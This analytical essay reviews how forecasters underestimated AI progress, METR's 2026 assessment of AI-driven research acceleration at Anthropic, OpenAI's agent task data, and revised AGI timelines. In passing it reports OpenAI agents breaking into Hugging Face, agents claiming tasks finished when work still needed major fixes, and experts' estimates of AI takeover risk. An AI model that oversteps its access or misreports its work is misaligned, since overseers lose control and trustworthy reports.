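In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI, as *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains. Language models scored much higher than either group had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts.

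The participants had also estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Benjamin Todd, whose March 2025 article argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed the next round of forecasts in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened, and includes his own answers as a member of the institute's panel from August 2025. The table also draws on the institute's figures. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult competitive-programming problems.

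| Question | Larger groups | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | mostly lower than Todd | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | averages well below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
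| Work tasks done with AI at end of 2025 | 4% | within his range | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue at end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | researchers about 2054 | 7% chance by end of 2027 | apparently September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | no | no | no |

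The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. The corrections may account for some of the rise, but they do not explain how the score reached 94% when one of the more optimistic forecasters did not expect 97% until more than three years later.

The mathematics forecasts were the least accurate. Even the expert panel, surveyed in 2025, gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result about a year later or sooner. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who had expected something like it, in a forecast that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

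The time-horizon forecasts show how a sensible group can make this kind of error. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would require the horizon to double every seven months, almost exactly the rate METR had measured in its first study. More recently, horizons had doubled every four months, a rate that gives a little over six hours, which was Todd's forecast. The experts had in effect extrapolated the older trend. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

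Todd says he made the same mistake in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the two trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Progress that is steady underneath usually shows up as an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor:

Odds = score ÷ (1 − score)

If a score rises from 10% to 20% in six months, its odds grow 2.25-fold, from 0.11 to 0.25. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the score reaches 36% a year from the start, 56% after 18 months and 74% after two years. A forecaster who adds ten points every six months would expect only 50% at two years. The error is largest in the middle of the curve, where several of these benchmarks were when the panel made its forecasts.

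Todd is scoring his own forecasts along with other people's, and he had publicly argued for short timelines, so the conclusion that nearly everyone was too slow suits him. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. By his count, about three of his informal projections from March 2025 were on track and three or four were too slow, but that count involves some judgement about what he had meant. He does report his failures, including the 7%, and the institute published most of the group forecasts before the results were known. Its own scoring of the 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, so the general finding doesn't depend on trusting Todd.

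His verdict on the heads of AI companies is less secure. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected anything they promised in six months to take between six and 18. That verdict applies to their short-range claims. The dates that Amodei and Hassabis gave in January 2025 for much more capable AI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet.

### The economy as forecast

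Most forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. Todd himself wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". Data centre construction has become a visible part of American output, but it reflects spending on AI rather than what AI can do.

The forecasters deserve only modest credit for this, because large economies seldom change much in 18 months and "about the same as now" is usually a safe answer. The result doesn't favour long timelines over short ones, since people on both sides had predicted it. It is evidence against the view that a model able to saturate the hardest mathematics benchmark would already have transformed office work.

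The forecasting record on AI use falls somewhere between the records on benchmarks and on the economy. Work done with AI was about 1.4 times what most people had forecast. Revenue passed the superforecasters' year-end figure about five months early, and Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $200 billion by the end of the year, which would make Todd's figure of $225 billion look reasonable. Forecasters underestimated both, but by less than they underestimated progress in mathematics and coding.

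### Whether the misses should shorten an AGI forecast

Imagine a forecaster who in 2025 expected a benchmark to be saturated in 2030 and AGI to arrive in 2050. The benchmark is saturated in 2026, after one year instead of five. What should happen to the second date depends on how the forecaster connects it with the first:

| Assumed connection | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| AGI comes 20 years after the benchmark, as before | 2046 |
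| All progress is five times as fast as expected | 2030 |
| The benchmark has no bearing on AGI | 2050 |

The claim in the middle row is too strong. If all progress were five times as fast as expected, AI use at work should also have been far ahead of the forecasts, but it was only moderately ahead. The benchmarks that surprised people most have answers that a program can check. Wiblin reports that METR and others consider how much feedback a field provides the best single predictor of how fast AI will improve there. The panel's definition of AGI also covers many occupations where feedback is scarce.

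Each miss also made a high score on the test weaker evidence of AGI than it had seemed in advance. An AI can now solve nearly all of FrontierMath but can't do most other intellectual work, which many people before 2026 would have guessed such an AI could do.

But the last row is also too strong. Some long forecasts depend on the belief that progress will soon slow down, which the panel seems to have held, and the record is direct evidence against it. The median expert did not expect an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours in April 2026 takes 2.4 doublings, and even at seven months per doubling that would happen by September 2027. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 assumed roughly that pace, so their two answers together imply an abrupt slowdown starting in 2027. Toby Ord has given reasons to expect one, but a group that has repeatedly underestimated progress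 needs good reasons to predict a slowdown again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one measure of how much forecasters think they would revise their estimates. Participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so even then they would think such rapid progress unlikely.

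How much someone should correct a late date depends on why they chose it. A person who expected the trends to slow should move it earlier, perhaps by many years. Someone like Erdil, who accepted that mathematics and coding would advance quickly but thought agency in ordinary jobs was a separate problem, has much less to revise. The panel probably contains both kinds of people, so its 2050 date is more likely to be too late than too early, though we can't tell from the record by how much. Its members also answered in the spring, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

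## September to November 2026: measuring AI's effect on AI research inside the laboratories

When the panel answered in the spring, almost nobody outside the AI companies could see how much AI was speeding up research inside them. Short forecasts depend heavily on that speed-up, and most evidence for it had come from employees' opinions of their own productivity. Better measurements appeared between September and November 2026. Anthropic estimated how much of its research its Claude models lead, OpenAI and Google reported how often AI succeeds at the real tasks their staff give it, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

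| What someone measured | Who measured it | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's models | METR, with Anthropic's data | growth of a benchmark index before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast since then |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | its own models rate the work | under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Pace of OpenAI's models | OpenAI | growth of its own version of the ECI | 16.4 points a year, against 14 in Epoch AI's estimate |
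| Success at OpenAI's research tasks | OpenAI | an AI classifier reviews real work sessions | 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours |
| Success at Google's tasks | Google | a similar chart for a single period | 80% on tasks of about nine minutes |

These results seem to conflict. Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled while OpenAI's had risen by about a sixth, and AI led a quarter of the research at one company but failed a fifth of nine-minute tasks at another. Much of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things.

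### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and information on training computation, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on agents, according to the blog thezvi, which quotes the report at length. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

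METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely. Ideas get harder to find, and much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace would take a large increase in other inputs. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

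METR also looked for bottlenecks that would block progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computation for experiments, and found no significant ones. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted material, but it acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than they should have to. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could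 give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress.

His reason is plausible, but it leaves the public with one organisation's reading of data that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this is only mild confirmation because he is not neutral.

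METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August, and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

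### How to tell that progress has sped up

The figure of 1.9 comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple way to test for a change of pace is to plot each model's score against its date and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen time:

Score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

Here *t* is the date in years and *t*₀ is the date of the suspected change, October 2025. The score starts at *a* and rises by *b* points per year before the change and *b* + *c* points per year after it. The acceleration is therefore (*b* + *c*) ÷ *b*. If scores rose by 15 points per year at first and 28.5 points per year later, the acceleration is 1.9.

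A single unusually good model can be mistaken for a faster pace of improvement. In this invented example, a company's best score is 150 in October 2025 and had been rising by 15 points a year. In one case, it rises 1.9 times as fast from then on. In the other, it keeps rising at the old pace, except for one jump of 7.5 points in the spring.

| Date | One sudden gain, otherwise the old pace | 1.9 times the old pace |
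|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 165.0 | 164.3 |
| July 2026 | 168.8 | 171.4 |
| October 2026 | 172.5 | 178.5 |

Nobody could tell the two cases apart in April, but by October they differ by six points. Anthropic's public record was ambiguous in the same way. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

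Companies release models some time after training them, so unreleased models provide the later scores needed to settle the question. METR had data on three of them, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its Haiku 5.5 system card, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7. Adding new unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made a single jump a much less likely explanation.

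The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which does not include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

The 1.4 figure suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from a slow start. Naam argues that much of it was Anthropic catching up with the leading developers, and METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. In the example above, a pace of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an early pace of 15, but only 1.4 times a more normal 20. For a forecast about the whole field, 1.4 is probably the safer figure, while the comparison within Anthropic is more useful for judging how much AI helps a company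 that uses it heavily.

METR also notes that AECI is made up of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other tasks. But the estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR saw had risen recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is.

### Why "12 times as productive" counts for little

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that.

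METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026). People answered quickly and with little thought, and one employee's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. Faster coding, for example, doesn't shorten an experiment's running time. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and wording, and noted that people judge their own productivity badly. METR's 2025 trial with experienced programmers had shown how large these errors can be.

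OpenAI asked its researchers a better question. It wanted to know what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team that is equally productive after losing 40% of its people has a gain from AI of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 1.7 times

A team whose members really worked 12 times as fast should be willing to lose 92% of its staff. The two companies use different models, and OpenAI's result is still based on the opinions of 101 people. But it is harder for people to give an impressive number when they are asked what they would sacrifice, and the result is close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR in the spring.

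Counting code gives intermediate results. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good as before and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. If coding and all other work matter equally to research, and only the code has increased, research output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, output doubles. Kwa's calculation is sensible, but other people at METR disagree with its assumptions.

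Epoch AI studied the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each change without AI. Among the 41 core contributors, 8% of individual working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure, up from 1% at the end of 2025. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest for a typical change. Epoch AI regards them as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something simpler. They are good evidence that engineers now produce much more code, but they don't show how much faster the models improve as a result.

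### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano looked at inputs more broadly. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, their analysis suggests that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much AI contributed. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training, because a company can also spend more on staff and on computation for experiments.

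Experiments are the subject of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

Pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Labour includes both people and AI. The same doubling of pace can come from very different changes:

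| Research labour | Research computation | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | unchanged | 3.9 times |

If labour and computation both doubled, labour contributed 55% of the acceleration. Applying that share to METR's 80% would give 44% for AI's labour, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. In the last row, a true 12-fold gain in labour would have much more than doubled the pace of software progress, even with no extra computation. The first row is a minimum because models also improve through larger training runs. If that part did not accelerate, software progress had to more than double for overall progress to double.

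Tadepalli's argument shows that extra computation could explain much of the acceleration, but Anthropic's incentive to buy it doesn't establish how much the company bought. The public would need Anthropic's figures to know, and those were among the sensitive data METR saw. OpenAI's record is ambiguous for the same reason. The company reported in September that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of computation had also grown a lot.

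The shares also overlap, because each input makes the other more useful. In the second row of the table, removing the extra labour would reduce the pace from 2 to 1.4 times, a loss of 63% of the gain. Removing the extra computation instead would reduce it to 1.5 times, a loss of 54%. The two losses add up to more than 100%, so AI could have caused most of the acceleration even if computation also explains much of it.

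The cause matters for forecasts because an acceleration that came mostly from AI's labour could continue as the models improved, while one that also needed twice as much computation for experiments would depend on the supply of chips. Neither explanation shows that the research loop could sustain itself without more chips and staff.

### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Anthropic created the R&D Automation Index to measure the first. By this index, the share of research work that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

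An S-shaped curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 50% in October and 90% early in 2027. METR's interviews are a reason not to extrapolate the index this way. At the end of October, Anthropic's staff were still telling METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, not through contributions of its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. Leading work under supervision is evidently well short of doing it independently. The index also relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, which would inflate it if they overrate AI's contributions.

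OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its models. The pretraining researchers credited only people for the ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every important idea in both models.

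These are a few people's recollections, but they fit Greenblatt's view in the spring that AI's judgement was improving more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. The pattern may not last long. One of the researchers said he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Why OpenAI's acceleration looks smaller

OpenAI's best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

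This is weaker evidence of a slow loop than it appears, because the two figures overlap in time. Any speedup after August 2025 would also have raised the average since late 2024, making the difference look smaller. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and restricted other work for longer. Still, a doubling like Anthropic's should show up more clearly than this. The result fits better with the 1.4 that METR found after including other companies' models.

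By October, agents at OpenAI were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth at least $23,000. If the pace of progress rose by only about a sixth over the same period, most of the extra work must have had little effect on the models, or will only affect later ones.

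In November OpenAI also proposed tracking improvements in pretraining perplexity, which requires neither benchmarks nor opinions. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, it published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The measure would be hard to distort through the choice of tasks, but it would miss everything that models gain from reinforcement learning.

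### Success at real research tasks

OpenAI's task data came from an AI classifier that read records of researchers' work with agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an unclear result. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

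Results varied greatly by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists some of the broader categories.

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
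| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Someone who learns which two-hour jobs agents do well, and gives them only those, will see a higher success rate even if the model is no better. But as researchers come to trust agents, they may also hand over harder jobs of the same length, and the success rate will then rise more slowly than the models improve.

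### Naam's argument that the graphs are wrong

Ramez Naam thinks these records should replace benchmark graphs. In November he calculated that AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google had published its chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

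He compared these lengths with what benchmarks imply. In METR's data, the 80% time horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's score can be used to estimate its horizon. By that conversion, models should have managed tasks of about nine hours at OpenAI and six hours at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks they did manage. Benjamin Todd had used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, more than 100 times Naam's 16 minutes.

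That last comparison probably mixes two success rates. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so Todd's 30 to 40 hours is about what one would expect at 50% if the 80% horizon is nine hours. It is possible to estimate both horizons from OpenAI's data by fitting METR's curve to the two groups of tasks and treating them as typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
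|---|---|---|---|
| Success at two to four hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

These estimates are rough. The 80% horizons lie well outside the groups used to calculate them, although October's agrees with Naam's. At 50% success, Todd's estimate and OpenAI's tasks differ by a factor of 14 to 18, rather than by more than 100.

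Some of the remaining gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the task, and in its small test, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. If OpenAI's classifier based its estimates on a researcher who knew the project, a task it rated at two hours could be a 10- to 36-hour task by METR's method. That might account for the whole gap at 50% success. At 80%, it would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

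The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one task in ten at OpenAI fails because the request was unclear or a tool was broken, leaving those tasks out raises October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. Naam has already made some allowance for such failures, but nobody knows the correct amount. METR's benchmark has few of them because METR's staff remove broken tasks. Employers have to deal with all of them, so Naam is right that the benchmark overstates what an agent can do unsupervised in a company.

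### Whether the gap matters

If both horizons keep doubling at the same speed, the shorter one only trails the longer one by a fixed time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. That delay matters to a company planning for next year, but it wouldn't move a forecast from 2030 to 2050. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for large gaps, but his more important claim is that this gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted.

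The estimates in the table support him at 80% success, where the horizon grew so little that it would take about 19 months to double. But at 50% it doubled in about five months, which isn't much slower than the benchmarks. The choice between them has a very large effect on the date. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would arrive as follows:

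| Doubling time on real tasks | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months | November 2029 |
| 5 months | August 2030 |
| 12 months | early 2036 |
| 19 months | 2041 |

The two growth rates differ because agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. If most failures on short tasks come from vague requests and unreliable tools, companies can fix some of them without better models, and the 80% horizon could then rise quickly. If agents fail because they misunderstand what people want or don't notice their own mistakes, progress may stay slow. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents reported tasks as finished when the work still needed major corrections, which suggests that at least some failures are of the second kind.

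The success rate an agent needs to be useful depends on how long its work takes to check. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks saves a researcher a lot of time if each result can be checked in five minutes, but even 80% may not be enough if checking takes as long as doing the job. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against AI replacing researchers in the next year, but they are compatible with AI speeding up research substantially, as METR found at Anthropic. His longer-term conclusion needs more data, because seven months is a short period from which to estimate a growth rate, especially while researchers are changing which tasks they give to agents.

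METR has also been trying to make its benchmarks more like real work, and Naam credits it for this. METR's November tasks showed that models were still poor at designing useful tests, and OpenAI's records show a similar weakness. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's researchers had agents write, although the researchers' use of agents for every other kind of research work had increased since January.

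## November 2026: the forecasts after the METR assessment

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts only slightly in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that better evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November, and the group replaced its forecast dates within a week.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved further, from about 2030 to 2027, according to reactions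 collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### From METR's finding to a date

METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same figure:

Pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (overall pace − 1) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

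This is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, this effect would take at least 2.6 times as much research labour.

The group then looked for the point in *AI 2027* at which AI has the same effect. Early in the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up by less, because better algorithms are only one source of better models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, the group reproduced the scenario in its own model and found that overall progress reaches 1.7 times its old pace around April 2027. Anthropic would therefore be about five months ahead of the scenario.

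This reverses the group's February finding that AI's speed-up of research was growing at only 17% of the scenario's pace, the worst result of any measure it checked. Part of the change must come from better information, since METR saw internal data that nobody outside had in February.

To get a date, the group ran its existing model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. It also tried several simpler methods.

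| Method | What it assumes | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | AI speeds up research further as it improves | median February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | the recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | each point adds more than the last | July or December 2027 |
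| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | the recent trend continues | late 2027 |
| Productivity that employees report | exponential growth continues | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | the research loop sustains itself through software alone | some time in 2027 |

The filtered model gives a later date if its runs must also show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this condition excludes the fastest-growing runs. Going from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November more than triples the gain from AI, from 0.2 to 0.7, but most runs that reach 1.7 by November grow even faster.

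### The step that carries the forecast

The methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Lifland and colleagues used the filtered model to judge which settings were plausible for the straight-line extrapolation of research taste, so METR's finding influences both. The methods based on employees' reports and the automation shares don't depend on that finding, and they give later dates.

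A faster pace alone wouldn't explain the new forecasts. When the update came out, Kokotajlo's earlier median was about 26 months away. Lifland's was about 44 months away, if "about 2030" means the middle of the year. Dividing the remaining time by the new pace gives these dates:

| | Earlier median | Progress 1.4 times as fast | Progress 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | end of 2028 | May 2028 | end of 2027 |
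| Lifland | mid-2030 | June 2029 | October 2028 |

Even these dates are probably too early, because both forecasters had already expected some acceleration. To reach 2027, Lifland also had to conclude that AI was closer to an SAR than he had thought, or that progress would keep accelerating.

METR's 80% guess supports both conclusions. If AI is already speeding up progress this much, it must be better at research than the group had believed, and further improvements should speed up research even more. In the median run that passed the filter, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

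There is direct evidence that AI's research taste is not that good. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited only people with the ideas behind the model released that month, and METR did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful. But AI can speed up research even without good taste. One Anthropic researcher told METR that he now tries more ideas because he no longer needs a day or two to code each one and get the experiment running, and others hand agents ten ideas at a time, as 凤凰网 reports. When researchers can test ten ideas quickly, choosing the best one in advance matters less. If this explains most of the acceleration, people are still supplying the judgement that an SAR would need, and February 2027 is much too early.

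The filter also assumes that 1.7 is correct. Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the group's models, put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Suppose the chance was 4%, and that METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, METR would report the speed-up correctly 32 times and wrongly 96 times, so only a quarter of its reports of a speed-up would be correct.

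Few people would trust the August model enough to dismiss METR's evidence because of it. But anyone who accepts that evidence must conclude that the model was seriously wrong, and the filtered forecast still comes from that model. The group looked for the mistake in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The straight-line extrapolation is a safer guide than the February date because it leaves out most of the model, though it still assumes that research taste will keep improving at the recent pace.

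### The range of forecasts

Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in three public lectures that month and in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He helped invent training models on human feedback, and until 2026 he was head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano thinks that if nobody slows development, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

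Christiano argued partly from mathematics, saying AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but expects the far greater investment in it to help. The comparison is good evidence that a field can change very quickly once AI becomes good at it. Like Patel's version, it is weaker evidence about how much a chip shortage would slow AI research.

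Christiano also saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years, whereas Toby Ord expects it to slow from 2027. Christiano told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. A takeover requires both very capable AI and a failure to control it, so these figures are not dates for AGI.

Ajeya Cotra of METR gave no new date, but she said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes her comment. In its formal review of the mid-July models, METR leaned towards thinking that they had not crossed the threshold, as did Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. Cotra's judgement takes in the newer data, so the two judgements can both be right.

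Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but that some were overreacting. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

At Google DeepMind, co-founder Shane Legg gave a better-than-even chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a lower standard than TED-AI, which has to match top experts. In October Demis Hassabis had said AGI was two to three years away.

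| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | SAR | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow the government | about 33% within a year |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | minimal AGI | above 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | between late 2028 and late 2029 |

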